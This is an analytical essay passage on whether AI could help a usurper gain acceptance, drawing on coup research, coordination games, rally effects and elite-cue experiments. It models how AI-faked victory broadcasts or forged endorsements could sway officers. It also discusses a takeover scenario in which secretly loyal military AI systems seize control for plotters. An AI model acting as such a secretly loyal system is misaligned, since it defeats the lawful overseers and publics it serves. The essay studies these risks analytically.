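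Brailey and colleagues mainly studied trust between people, which is different from legitimacy. After the coup, the share of people who trusted others they knew rose by about 13 percentage points, and trust in people of other religions rose by about 9 points. Trust in relatives and neighbors, already high, barely changed. The researchers think people turned to one another because they were no longer sure the state would protect them. If so, the rise in trust reflects doubt about the new government as much as anything else.

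The survey also measured trust in institutions, which is better evidence of how people viewed the new ruler. Trust in the president rose by 9 percentage points, from a little over half. Trust in the army, the police and the courts rose by about 3 points each. A rise that small could be due to chance in a survey of this size, but the survey could also have missed a real rise of several points.

The result for the president is the closest thing to a measurement of how fast a usurper gains the public's confidence, but it is hard to interpret. Brailey and colleagues suspect that many people were hiding their real views. Interviewers noted that respondents seemed less at ease after the coup, and fewer people agreed to take part in future surveys, which could reflect either fear or general anxiety. People interviewed in September were also presumably thinking of Damiba, and those interviewed in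 October of Traoré, who had replaced him. The 9 pp rise may therefore only mean that the new officer was more popular than one whose war against jihadists was going badly. Either way, the change came within two weeks, well before the online campaigns that later promoted Traoré.

Osaki and Shoji avoided the problem of fear by studying people in neighboring countries. When soldiers seized power in Guinea on 23 December 2008, hours after its longtime president died, Afrobarometer was interviewing people in Mali and Liberia. These respondents had no reason to fear Guinea's army, and Guinea's new rulers did not control their news. The researchers combined three answers into one score: whether people preferred democracy, wanted to choose leaders by election, and rejected army rule. Among 1,898 people interviewed within nine days of the coup, those interviewed after it scored 0.23 standard deviations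 higher, enough to move a person from the middle of the ranking to about the 59th percentile.

The score rose almost at once and had risen a little further a week later, even though early news reports described Guineans as welcoming the coup, which was bloodless and came with a promise of elections. Osaki and Shoji suggest that people began to worry about a coup at home.

Beliefs about who should rule can therefore shift within days without a persuasion campaign. In the one case where people could speak freely, their beliefs shifted against soldiers taking power. Guineans may not have felt the same, because unlike the Malians and Liberians, they had lived under the old president.

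### Which kinds of acceptance formed in days

Compliance and acquiescence came fastest. In Burkina Faso, Damiba negotiated guarantees for his safety and agreed to step down on 2 October, two days after Traoré moved against him. The borders reopened and the curfew ended the same day. Peru's army complied from the first evening. AI could not shorten waits like these by much, because they lasted two days at most.

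Approval also appeared within days, but mainly where people already despised the government or institution the new ruler removed. It could also disappear quickly. Damiba was popular too when he took power in January 2022, but he lost that support within months because he failed to contain the insurgency.

None of these cases shows people coming to believe, within days or weeks, that a new ruler had a right to stay. Peruvians who approved of the coup on day two still wanted a congress. Fujimori won 64 percent of the vote in 1995, three years after the coup, which is better evidence of legitimacy than any early poll. Even then, according to Conaghan, his support often disappeared when pollsters asked about human rights, the military or the constitution, and his pursuit of a third term turned many Peruvians against him. He resigned in November 2000 while in Tokyo. Twenty years after the coup,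 Torres found that 47 percent of Peruvians thought it had been necessary, but only 37 percent said they would approve of it if they were back in 1992.

AI would therefore matter most to a ruler in Serrano's position. The public was quiet, he had little prior approval, and the army was watching the public's response before deciding whether to back him. His broadcasts failed to change that response in the week he had.

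## How soldiers, officials and politicians choose whom to obey

After President Serrano closed Guatemala's Congress, the army spent a week watching the public before he fell. An officer in that position needs to know what the other officers are going to do, because he may lose his career or his life if he backs one side and they back the other. He learns little about this from a speech defending the president's decision.

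### Battles, elections and coordination games

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh builds a general theory of coups on this problem. He used 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000. According to Anderson's *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (2016), Singh counted an attempt as a success if it displaced the government for at least a week.

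The theory has two older alternatives. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), Edward Luttwak's handbook on coups treats a coup as a battle that the side with better secrecy, speed and tactics will probably win. Other writers treat a coup as a violent election, in which each side tries to convince soldiers and politicians that it is right.

Singh rejects both accounts. Soldiers on both sides of a coup serve the same state and would like to run it, so they avoid wrecking it in a civil war, and the losing side usually surrenders or flees. As for elections, most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed told him their political beliefs had little to do with whom they backed. They felt responsible for their men as well as themselves, and chose the side more likely to win.

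Singh therefore describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing, like drivers choosing a side of the road. Officers may join a side they dislike, or even one that is losing, if they believe most of their colleagues are about to join it. Popularity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a coup to succeed. Tom Davidson, explaining Singh's theory on AXRP, said that a tenth of an army might be enough even if two thirds of it privately favored the government, as long as those two thirds did not know how many they were. Hume's usurper also depended on his opponents not knowing how many they were.

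Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. The eighth is the Soviet coup of August 1991, which failed although the senior commanders supported it. According to Singh, Boris Yeltsin's side spread exaggerated reports that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey and called off the attack on parliament, so in this case a false impression of who was stronger hurt the people trying to seize power.

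The statistical evidence is weaker. Coups led by senior officers succeed more often, and so do coups in countries where earlier ones succeeded. Singh thinks both facts make a claim of victory easier to believe. Sutton (2016), reviewing the book in *Seizing Power*, objects that generals may simply command more force. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this, because it finds that the plotters with the least firepower succeed most often. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* raises a different objection, that plotters may be able to broadcast, and be listened to, only because the army already regards the government as illegitimate. If so, the effect credited to the broadcast comes from the army's existing view of the government.

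*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) uses a larger dataset and sorts coup attempts between 1950 and 2021 by how much participation they attracted. All 198 narrow conspiracies failed, and 71 of the 82 broadly supported attempts succeeded. This does not settle the matter, because broad support would also help in a battle or an election.

Orbach, a historian of the German and Japanese armies, thinks Singh dismisses political belief too quickly. On 20 July 1944, German officers who had planted a bomb near Hitler told their colleagues that the whole army had joined them, and for a few hours many were inclined to believe it. Then Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, and even supporters of the plot began to desert it. In February 1936, junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and on the first day some of Japan's senior commanders were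 inclined to support them. The emperor ordered the army to put the rising down and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself, and it was over within four days.

Both cases also fit a modified version of Singh's theory. A Japanese colonel had reason to abandon the rebels if he expected other officers to obey the emperor, whether or not he revered the emperor himself. Legitimacy therefore matters in a coup even if every officer is selfish, because shared beliefs about who has a right to command help officers predict what the others will do. An old government has this advantage on the first day of a coup, so a new ruler has to give officers some other reason to expect that their colleagues will obey the new ruler.

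### Common knowledge

Suppose that ten colonels each receive a private message saying that the main garrison has joined the general. None knows whether the other nine have heard the news, so each still has reason to hesitate. If an announcer reads the message on national radio, every colonel hears it and knows that the others heard it too. The message is then common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Singh takes the idea from the game theorist Michael Chwe's book *Rational Ritual*, according to a review on the political science website Good Authority.

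This explains why plotters so often try to seize the radio station. It also explains why coup leaders sometimes gather commanders and tell them that everyone present has already agreed, a tactic Davidson draws from Singh's book. If nobody objects, each commander sees all the others stay silent.

Personalized AI messaging is a poor way to create common knowledge. A system that writes to ten colonels separately might convince all of them that the general will win, but each would still have to guess what the others had read. If they knew the messages were personalized, they might suspect that their colleagues had received different ones. Singh made a similar point about social media on the radio program On the Media in July 2016, saying that Twitter is good at spreading information but "spreads it privately". He thought Twitter would matter more in coups as it came closer to reaching a very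 large audience at once, as broadcasters do.

A colonel might follow a broadcast even when he has good intelligence that it is false. *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability* (Tyson and Smith, 2018) models a regime's supporters and opponents as two groups, each of which has to coordinate among its own members and against the other. In the model, well-informed people respond to poor public information just as strongly as badly informed people do, because they expect others to act on it.

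### One officer's decision

An officer has to decide whether to join a coup. He gains 3 if he backs the winning side, loses 7 if he backs the losing side, and gets 0 if he waits. Only the ratio of the gain to the loss matters. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*, joining is worth 3*p* − 7(1 − *p*) to him on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 70 percent. Baker and colleagues use the same rule in their model, where the threshold is 1/(1 + benefit/cost). By the same arithmetic, the officer actively backs the government if he puts the coup's chances below 30 percent, and he waits if he puts them between 30 and 70 percent.

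Other people have different thresholds. A tax clerk might also gain 3 by obeying the eventual winner but lose only 1 by obeying the loser, since nobody expects her to judge who the lawful government is. She will obey the new ruler if she thinks the coup has more than a 25 percent chance of succeeding. A politician who endorses the coup on television might also gain 3 but lose 27, because he could go to prison if it fails, so he would need the chance to be above 90 percent. This is one reason routine government work often continues while prominent people stay silent.

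Suppose an officer thinks a coup has a 50 percent chance of succeeding. He also believes that plotters who are going to win broadcast a convincing claim of victory 90 percent of the time, while those who are going to lose do so 30 percent of the time. If he hears such a claim, his estimate rises to 75 percent and he joins the plotters. If he hears nothing, it falls to 12.5 percent and he backs the government.

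Suppose AI makes such claims easy to fabricate, complete with video of generals pledging their support, so that losing plotters produce one 80 percent of the time. The ratio then falls from 3 to 1.125 (90 divided by 80).

| | He hears a claim of victory | He hears none |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes are difficult | 75%: joins the coup | 12.5%: backs the government |
| Fakes are cheap, and he knows it | 53%: waits | 33%: waits |

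Once officers expect fakes, they give the claim little weight, as they do the forged garrison report. They also read less into silence, so easy fabrication slows down both sides.

Faked broadcasts speed coordination only while officers underestimate how often losing plotters can produce them. An officer who still believes that losers rarely manage a convincing broadcast will put the plotters' chance of winning at 75 percent after a fake one. If enough officers make the same mistake in the same hour, they can make the false claim true by acting on it. With these numbers, a convincing broadcast is still enough to win the officer over until losing plotters can produce one about 39 percent of the time.

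The officer's initial estimate matters even more. Anderson argues that a country where bloodless coups are normal needs a different analysis from one where a coup is a complete break with legitimacy, as it was in Chile in 1973. In an old democracy, the officer might initially give the coup a 5 percent chance of success. The same broadcast would then raise his estimate only to about 14 percent. To raise it to 70 percent, the broadcast would have to be 44 times as likely to come from a winning coup as from a losing one. A computer-fabricated recording is unlikely to remain such strong evidence for long.

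Officers who distrust what they see on a screen can look for evidence that takes effort or risk to produce. Singh told On the Media that viewers believe a general who announces a coup in person because he would be unlikely to take the risk unless he expected to succeed. A synthetic video can copy his face without putting him in danger, but the real general can deny it unless he can't communicate or also prefers to wait. Officers can also telephone people they know or send someone to look at the barracks gate. These checks take hours or perhaps days, far less than the weeks the skeptics have in mind.

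If everyone waits, the advantage goes to whichever side can manage without further support, which may or may not be the government. Waiting put Serrano at a disadvantage in Guatemala because he needed the army to act for him. But a general whose troops already hold the capital may only need the other regiments to stay in their barracks.

### Turkey, July 2016

The coup plotters in Turkey seized the state broadcaster and had a newscaster read a statement that they had taken control. The claim looked plausible for a while, and Twitter users spread rumors that President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was on a plane over Germany, asking for asylum. Then he appeared live on the private channel CNN Türk, speaking through an iPhone. Angry crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks, all the major opposition parties denounced the coup, and it had failed by morning.

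The example shows why Erdoğan's appearance could do so much damage to the coup. Suppose the statement has brought an officer's estimate of the coup's chance of success to 75 percent, and he is ten times as likely to see the president live on air if the coup is failing as if it is winning. Seeing the president lowers his estimate to 23 percent, low enough for him to back the government. Erdoğan only had to be visibly free on a channel that officers knew other officers were watching, without having to win an argument about who should rule Turkey.

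Singh blames the failure of Turkey's 2016 coup attempt on how the plotters carried it out. They left CNN Türk on the air until it was too late, and because a newscaster read their anonymous statement, nobody knew which generals, if any, stood behind it. The Strategy Bridge treats the coup attempt as evidence against his argument, since the plotters controlled major broadcasters and still lost. Singh's defense risks being circular, because someone can find a fault in the message after any failed coup. The view of coups as battles also explains part of what happened. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, a study of coups from 1950 to 2017, found that coups were more likely to succeed when plotters captured the leader, and Turkey's plotters did not capture Erdoğan.

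Orbach concludes more broadly that nobody can monopolize information in a modern country with many television channels and social media. Each side in a coup will have to make its case while the other is making its own, and each will try to make the other's news look fake. He also thinks the coup attempt in Turkey should lead Singh to reconsider his view that street protests do not stop coups. Many of Erdoğan's critics opposed the coup because they thought it worse than his rule, and officers could see their opposition.

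AI could weaken the kind of evidence that saved Erdoğan. If viewers expected a government's supporters to fake a video call from a president who was really in custody, a call might be only twice as likely when a coup was failing as when it was succeeding. The officer would then be 60 percent confident that the coup was failing, instead of 75 percent, and would wait. A president could still answer a known journalist's questions live or walk into a crowd, but both take longer than a telephone call, and walking into a crowd is dangerous. The plotters could benefit without producing a perfect fake themselves, as long as people knew that perfect fakes exist.

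### What formal models add

The officer in the example knew exactly how often losing plotters could fake a victory. Real officers would have to guess, and *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond 2011, final version 2013) shows why that matters. In the model, a regime knows its own strength but its many citizens do not. The regime falls if the share of citizens who act against it is greater than its strength, which is a number between 0 and 1 in the cases where their choices can decide the outcome. Each citizen forms an impression of that strength from several media outlets, and acts only if the chance of success looks high enough. The regime can spend resources to make itself look stronger. Citizens are rational and know that it does this, but they cannot observe how much.

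If citizens needed a 70 percent chance of success before acting, a regime that couldn't manipulate information would fall whenever its strength was below 0.3. A regime that can manipulate information survives at any strength above zero, provided citizens have enough information. Plentiful information gives citizens similar impressions of the regime's strength, so a small exaggeration can deter almost all of them from acting. They can't simply subtract the exaggeration, because regimes of different strengths exaggerate by different amounts and citizens can't pool what they know. Propaganda would achieve nothing if every regime exaggerated equally, because citizens could then allow for it.

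Edmond distinguishes the quantity of information from its reliability, meaning how far media outlets resist the regime's preferred story. Whenever a greater quantity helps the regime, greater reliability hurts it, and a given percentage change in reliability has exactly twice the effect of the same change in quantity. He thinks radio and mass newspapers helped the totalitarian governments of the early twentieth century because they increased quantity while reducing reliability. AI-generated news would help a new ruler in the same way if it reached people mainly through outlets the ruler controlled.

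The model describes an established regime, though, and its citizens start with no opinion about the regime's strength and decide only once. In the basic version, no one campaigns against the regime. When Lukyanov and Makhmudova give an opposition leader the same power to manipulate in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, a regime on the brink of collapse does best to avoid propaganda. A usurper who is barely holding on may therefore gain less from propaganda than a secure one.

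Baker and colleagues made a rare attempt to test such models against real coups. They estimated how past attempts would have gone if participants had been better informed. The rate of coordination errors, such as crowds joining a coup that then failed, fell by about half, while the number of successful coups rose only slightly from 173. This suggests that the quality of information mostly affects who ends up on the losing side, but the estimate is fragile. The data contained only three coordination errors, and the researchers had to infer participation from rough labels such as "popular" and "conspiratorial". They also varied how precise people's information was but did not introduce lies that all favored one side, which is the danger Edmond describes.

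*Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup* (Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin, 2021) models how citizens decide whether to protest to bring back a ruler whom officers have removed. Citizens prefer a good ruler to a bad one. Protesting is a burden, but they get extra satisfaction from taking part in a protest that restores a good ruler. Suppose that 40 percent of citizens must protest to reverse the coup, and that this satisfaction is worth half of the greatest burden protesting can impose. If citizens are certain that the ousted ruler was good, the model gives a 30 percent chance of reversal. If they think there is a 75 percent chance that he was good, the chance of reversal falls to 15 percent. At 50 percent or below it is zero, so persuading them further that he was bad makes no difference.

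In this model, the plotters need only make people doubt the ruler they overthrew, and being popular themselves gains them nothing. Creating that doubt takes a much smaller change in belief than convincing people that the new ruler has a right to govern. The coup itself can create some of the doubt. If officers know the ruler better than the public does, citizens may reasonably infer from the coup that he was bad. Officers can exploit this inference by sometimes removing a good ruler. Free media help the ousted ruler because they may already have given citizens a reason to think well of him, so a dictator who fears his own officers may tolerate some press freedom.

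Capozza's *When Coups Win* models a small core of plotters who strike as soon as their prospects justify the risk of execution. Only arms, command and closeness to power count, so adding ordinary supporters doesn't help. Winners purge losers, which gives undecided officers a reason to commit early. Suppose the officer in the earlier example expects to lose 4 if he waits and the coup succeeds. The chance of success he needs before joining drops from 70 percent to 50, so fear of a purge makes even weak evidence sufficient, such as the devalued broadcast, which brings his estimate to 53 percent.

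Fear has limits in the model because officers will not join a junta they expect to turn on them too. Capozza also argues that the success rate of coups stays near one half because plotters wait until they find the odds acceptable, whatever kind of regime they face. If he is right, an AI tool that made coups easier might lead to more attempts without raising the success rate, because plotters in weaker positions would start trying.

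### Replacing the people whose cooperation is needed

In the arguments so far, AI changes only what officers believe about one another. Davidson's challenge to the skeptics' first step goes further. If AI can replace the officers, it hardly matters how fast they accept a ruler. He cites an unpopular military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society refused to cooperate that the country could not function. If AI systems could do those people's jobs, their refusal would matter much less. Forethought adds that strikes and civil disobedience might stop working, and that a ruler could eventually replace even the supporters who helped him take power.

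The argument applies most directly to soldiers. Davidson thinks a president would find it very hard to use today's American armed forces in a coup, because their members are loyal to the Constitution and expect one another to be loyal too. In Singh's terms, each soldier predicts that the rest will refuse. Robots that replaced those soldiers would have whatever loyalties their makers and buyers gave them, and Davidson suspects that current law might allow robots designed simply to obey the commander in chief.

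One reply is that AI can't replace soldiers and officials unless governments and armies have already deployed it. Forethought accepts that its scenarios of loyal AI workforces depend on this. A general who seizes the capital can't have AI running the tax offices within days, however good the software is, unless somebody has already connected it to the accounts and authorised it to move money. A sitting president, by contrast, could introduce such systems over several years, citing efficiency or competition with a rival power, and the people installing them might see nothing unusual in it. The argument is therefore considerably stronger for self-coups than for sudden military coups.

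The people who run and supply the machines must also keep cooperating. Drones need ammunition, spare parts and repairs, and data centers need electricity. Sharp and Jenkins's point about the railway yard applies to a drone base if its technicians go home. Davidson observes that arms manufacturers have not staged coups, partly because soldiers have to use the weapons and partly because several competing companies would have to conspire. He expects autonomous weapons to remove the need for soldiers, and thinks conspiring could become easier if one or two companies come to dominate advanced AI. Forethought also assumes AI that can control robots capable of manual labor, and these robots could eventually take over the repairs.

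Until then, partial automation would leave a coordination game with fewer players. A few hundred engineers and commanders might be easier to watch, pay or frighten than an entire army, but each of them could do more damage by refusing. Davidson thinks partial replacement could be enough. If a tenth of a country's military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis, that tenth could take control before anyone else responded. Seeing those machines act would also influence the remaining human officers. A colonel who has watched a drone brigade take the airport on a general's orders has better evidence of the general's strength than any broadcast could give him.

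Even the president in Davidson's scenario does not try to rule by machines alone. Davidson expects him to use as little force as he can, because he benefits if people keep supporting him and seeing his leadership as legitimate. But he would not need their support right away. The best opportunity to stop him in this scenario comes before he seizes power, while legislators, procurement officials and engineers are still deciding whose orders the machines will follow.

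## How the public takes its lead in a crisis

Few citizens hear a reasoned case for a new ruler in the first days, but their views can still change, and an undecided army may be watching public opinion. People rationalize what has already happened, rally behind whoever leads them in an emergency, and adopt the positions of politicians they trust. These changes can happen within days, though researchers have mostly measured them around lawful events in democracies.

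### Making peace with what has already happened

Rationalization here means finding reasons to like a situation one can't escape. Kristin Laurin suspected that it rises sharply on the day an expected change takes effect. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reports three field studies Laurin timed around such days.

The smallest study concerned San Francisco's 2014 ban on selling plastic water bottles. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, Laurin surveyed 29 residents the day before the ban took effect and 50 the following week, and the later group viewed the ban more favorably. With so few people, the two groups could have differed from the start.

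That explanation works less well for Ontario, which banned smoking in public parks and on restaurant patios in 2015. Smokers first reported how much of their smoking they did in those places. Laurin then questioned 127 of them again two days before the ban and 121 two days after it. Those questioned before the ban gave much the same answers as they had the first time. Those questioned afterwards remembered smoking less in the banned places than they had first reported, as if they had little to lose from the ban.

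The third study came closest to a change of ruler. Laurin asked 621 Americans about Donald Trump in early December 2016, again shortly before he took office in January 2017, and within three days after the inauguration. In that last survey, they were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive about him as more negative. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes the same pattern among people who had preferred another candidate and among those who thought he had performed badly at the inauguration. The association's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that the pattern also held whether or not people said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion.

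But a ratio is little guide to how far opinion moved. If 30 percent of people had come to see Trump more favorably, 16 percent less favorably, and 54 percent had not changed their view, the ratio would still have been nearly two to one.

Laurin attributes the change to how real the presidency had come to feel, but the ceremony may also have contributed. Vox's *A new working paper might explain why teleprompter Trump comes off as "presidential"* (2018) describes an experiment in which researchers emailed a random part of their sample the day before the inauguration and encouraged them to watch. About an hour after it ended, everyone answered 22 questions, including whether Trump could work with Congress and would uphold democratic values. Those who had been encouraged to watch rated him higher, with the largest increase among people who had thought least of him, but they did not like his policies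 any better. William Howell, one of the researchers, said they were coming to terms with the fact that he was their president, which is closer to legitimacy than to approval. The effect lasted about a week, and the researchers found no trace of it months later.

All of these changes were lawful, and people had known for weeks or months that they were coming. A general who arrests the cabinet has no claim to office like Trump's election win, and for some time nobody can be sure that he will last.

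That uncertainty may matter more than the illegality. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) compared rationalization with reactance, in which people value a freedom more because someone threatens it. They told 76 students that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. Some students also read that the government would definitely lower the limits. Others read that the change would probably happen but still needed a majority of officials to vote for it. Compared with students who read only the experts' view, those who thought the change was certain liked lower limits more, and those who thought it was likely tended to like them less. Both effects came from students who drove often.

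A second experiment, with 258 Americans, tested reactions to a ban on phoning while driving. People said that phoning at the wheel mattered less to them when the ban was certain, but more when officials might still vote it down, even if the chance of that was small. Neither effect appeared when the ban applied to India, so people were not just judging whether the law was a good idea by how likely it was to pass.

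The samples were small, and a speed limit is a minor restriction. But if the pattern carries over to politics, a visible chance of reversing a takeover not only gives defenders time but also keeps citizens from accepting the new ruler. Laurin and colleagues suggested a similar effect in the uprisings then spreading through the Middle East, where news that one regime had fallen made others seem less permanent.

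By the same pattern, if a usurper can convince people that the matter is settled, some of them may start to think better of him without hearing any argument in his favor. That approval might later become legitimacy. AI-generated messages could start this process early by making the takeover look finished, but a rival cabinet still meeting in another city would tend to undo the effect. Laurin and colleagues also warn that some restrictions, such as a government announcing that it will arrange all marriages, may be too sudden or abhorrent for anyone to rationalize, even when they are certain to take effect. The end of elections in an old democracy might be another.

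### Rallying behind a leader in an emergency

Wars and attacks often bring a jump in support for a country's leader, which political scientists call the rally-round-the-flag effect. It can occur even when the leader's own policy has just failed. *International Crises and Public Support for President Clinton* (Brody, 2000) cites an average gain of 3.8 points in presidential approval across fifty crises between 1953 and 1991. Some rallies are far larger. Approval of President George W. Bush rose 35 points after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the gain lasted more than a year.

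John Mueller, whose 1973 book made the rally effect famous, attributed it to patriotism. Brody and Catherine Shapiro disagreed, because many crises that should have stirred patriotic feeling produced no rally. They argued that a rally appears if and only if opposition leaders refrain from open criticism. Most people know little about foreign affairs, and the range of opinion that reporters present comes largely from prominent politicians. If the opposition keeps quiet, the public hears only the president's account and has no obvious reason to doubt it.

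The events of February 1998 fit this account. Iraq had shut out United Nations arms inspectors, and President Bill Clinton prepared to bomb it. The crisis was on front pages for most of three weeks. Throughout, Republican leaders called Clinton's aims unclear and short-sighted, and no rally followed. In Gallup's polls, his approval was 69 percent at the start of the month, 66 percent during the crisis and 63 percent in early March.

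Brody acknowledges that hardened opinions of Clinton are another possible reason. About three quarters of the people who disapproved of him did so strongly, which left few who might have changed their minds. The study behind the 3.8-point average also found that the best predictor of a rally was whether Americans liked the president's purpose in using force. "If and only if" is therefore too strong, though opposition silence probably helps.

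The lockdowns of spring 2020 gave researchers better data. Bol, Giani and colleagues (2020) happened to have a survey running in fifteen Western European countries when seven of them confined people to their homes. In *The effect of COVID‐19 lockdowns on political support*, they compared people who answered just before a lockdown began with people who answered just after. Intentions to vote for the leader's party rose by about 4 percentage points, and trust in the government by about 3 points on a 100-point scale.

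Bol and colleagues think people were rewarding governments for a decision they judged necessary. If fear of the virus had been the cause, support should have risen with the number of deaths, but it did not. They also found no statistically clear effect from announcing a lockdown, as opposed to enforcing it. That would fit Laurin's theory as well as theirs, since a lockdown becomes real when police start to enforce it.

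*'Rally round the flag'* (Kritzinger and colleagues, 2021) compares Austria and France, where the opposition behaved differently. In Austria, every party in parliament backed the lockdown. Trust in the government, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from just below 0.5 in January to 0.7 in late March. It then declined over three months, fastest among people who had voted for opposition parties. In France, left-wing members of parliament voted against the emergency law or abstained, and trust rose only a little from about 0.3.

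This seems to support Brody and Shapiro, but France also had a worse epidemic than Austria, and at the peak 60 percent of French respondents thought the government was doing too little. The contrast also depends on the measure. *Europeans are rallying around the flag, but winter might be coming*, by the think tank Political Capital, compared voting polls and found that ruling parties had gained 5 points in both countries and 15 points in the Netherlands.

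Some rallies last much longer than Austria's. *From rally to reality* (Zoch and Wamsler, 2024) used a German panel of 21,001 people surveyed repeatedly between 2017 and 2022. Political trust was still above its pre-pandemic level about a year into the pandemic, then fell during the second year. A rally that long would outlast any window for reversal that the skeptics have in mind.

A usurper can't count on the public rallying to him, however. People rally to whoever they already regard as their government, and in a coup that is usually the person the plotters are trying to remove. Turkey's opposition parties backed Erdoğan in 2016, much as Austria's backed their chancellor. The danger is greater when a sitting president uses a real attack or epidemic as cover for taking powers that the law denies him, because he starts with the public's trust and his critics may hesitate to speak out.

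A new ruler might also silence his critics by force. Brody and Shapiro's mechanism depends on the public hearing only one account, which a censor can arrange. But people who know that soldiers have surrounded the newspapers can guess why nobody is objecting. Serrano's censorship in Guatemala quieted the public without making it enthusiastic.

### Following politicians people already trust

Most citizens have no settled view on whether a decree is constitutional, so they look to someone who seems to know, much as the jade seller in Guatemala looked to a retired general. The standard account comes from the political scientist John Zaller. In his account, people differ in how much political news they take in, and they tend to accept messages from their own side and resist the other side's. They answer pollsters from whatever considerations come to mind. The people who follow the news most closely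 move furthest toward the shared position when leaders of all parties agree, and furthest apart when leaders disagree. Hochschild accepts in *Should the Mass Public Follow Elite Opinion?* that the public usually follows, but reviews prominent cases in which it did not.

A leader can change supporters' opinions quickly. In April 2018, 31 percent of Republicans wanted American troops out of Syria and 35 percent did not. Trump suddenly ordered a withdrawal that December. Within days, 55 percent were in favor and 28 percent against, according to a London School of Economics blog post (2020). The two polls were eight months apart, so something else may explain part of the change. Syria was also a distant issue for most Americans, unlike the question of who governs them.

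Experiments on elections bear more directly on legitimacy, because someone who thinks an election was stolen will deny that the winner has a right to rule. *Endorsements from Republican politicians can increase confidence in U.S. elections* (Clayton and Willer, 2023) reports an experiment with 2,101 people. Some Republican voters read real statements by Republican politicians defending the 2020 presidential result. They trusted the result more than those who saw neutral material or similar statements by Democrats. The statements seem to have worked by changing what voters believed Republican politicians thought. Reading the statements did not measurably reduce support for the party.

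Cues can also take legitimacy away. Just Security's *Written Testimony* (2023) summarizes an experiment on Trump's attacks on the integrity of elections during the 2020 campaign. Reading these attacks lowered his supporters' trust in elections and made them more likely to believe that elections are rigged. A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election could use the same method, since he only needs to persuade his own side that the winner's claim is no better than his.

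### What people think everyone else believes

Courts give cues too, and their rulings seem to change people's perception of public opinion rather than their own opinions. In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples could marry anywhere in the country. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, surveyed 1,063 people in five waves before and after the ruling. Afterwards people thought that more Americans supported gay marriage, but their own views did not change.

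Before the ruling, Tankard and Paluck had also run an experiment in which they gave people an invented expert opinion that a ruling for gay marriage was either very likely or very unlikely. Those who thought it likely perceived more support for gay marriage among other Americans and also reported more support themselves. The real ruling did not produce the same change in personal views. Tankard's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, is that other commitments, such as religion, keep people's opinions stable. People have no comparable commitments behind their guesses about what strangers think.

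Such guesses matter because people often go along with what they believe others accept. A constitutional court that endorses a colonel, as Madagascar's did, might therefore change how people behave without changing what anyone thinks of him.

However, people in 2015 may have been responding to the celebrations rather than to the judges. Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?* describes the parades, the wedding pictures and the White House lit in rainbow colors. In 2022 the justices ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs*, and large protests against the ruling followed. Clark, Paluck and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, found that people's estimates of public support for legal abortion rose by 2.0 to 2.4 percentage points after the ruling, which they attribute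 to heavy coverage of the opposition to it.

If people take their cue from how others react, a friendly court helps a usurper less than it appears to. A ruling in his favor draws public attention to whether his rule is legitimate, and street protests against the ruling could then give people evidence that the country rejects him.

### When leaders split in public

The *Dobbs* surveys also measured belief in the Supreme Court's legitimacy. A draft of the ruling leaked on 2 May 2022, seven weeks before the official version, and surprised nearly everyone. Clark and colleagues questioned people shortly before the leak, and again in the days after the leak and after the ruling.

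| Change in the Court's perceived legitimacy | After the leak | After the ruling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | +3.2 pp | +4.6 pp | +7.8 pp |
| Democrats | −6.5 pp | −4.8 pp | −11.3 pp |

In a country with equal numbers of each, the average would have fallen by less than 2 points, so a poll that published only the average would have shown little change. Many scholars had believed that unpopular rulings had little effect on the Court's legitimacy.

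This seriously challenges the claim that legitimacy changes only slowly, since it changed here within days of a single decision, in both directions. But the Court was more than two centuries old, and the surveys recorded changes in an existing belief. They do not show people granting a new ruler the right to rule.

The evidence suggests that if a ruler seized power in a divided country, his own side would quickly come to see him as more legitimate and the other side would see him as less so. Whether that is enough to keep him in power depends on which side soldiers and officials support. A president whose supporters fill the army and the police could benefit from this split even if his average legitimacy across the country stayed the same.

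The critics who could hurt Trump most would come from his own party. In Clayton and Willer's experiment, Republican politicians' statements influenced Republican voters more than Democrats' statements did. But dissent within a party has limited effect when its leader is popular. Republicans in Congress objected to the Syria announcement for a month afterward, and according to the London School of Economics post, the episode was typical of their failure to curb Trump's influence on Republican voters. In a real crisis, Trump would also reply to his critics within the hour, whereas Clayton and Willer's participants read the politicians' statements without a new reply from him.

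### Forged endorsements and the people who can deny them

If a cue works by changing what voters think their leaders believe, a forged one should work just as well for as long as people accept it as real. An AI system can produce a fake recording of an opposition leader calling for calm and cooperation with the new government. The leader's obvious defense is to deny that it is real.

*The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections* (2023) reports that false claims of fraud reduced confidence in elections, mainly among Republicans and people who approved of Trump, and that corrections from mainstream sources did not measurably repair the damage. A politician's own denial of a forged endorsement ought to work better, because the politician knows their own opinion best and already has the audience's trust, which a fact-checker may lack. But neither the fraud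 experiment nor Clayton and Willer's tested a forged endorsement followed by a denial, so this is an argument by analogy.

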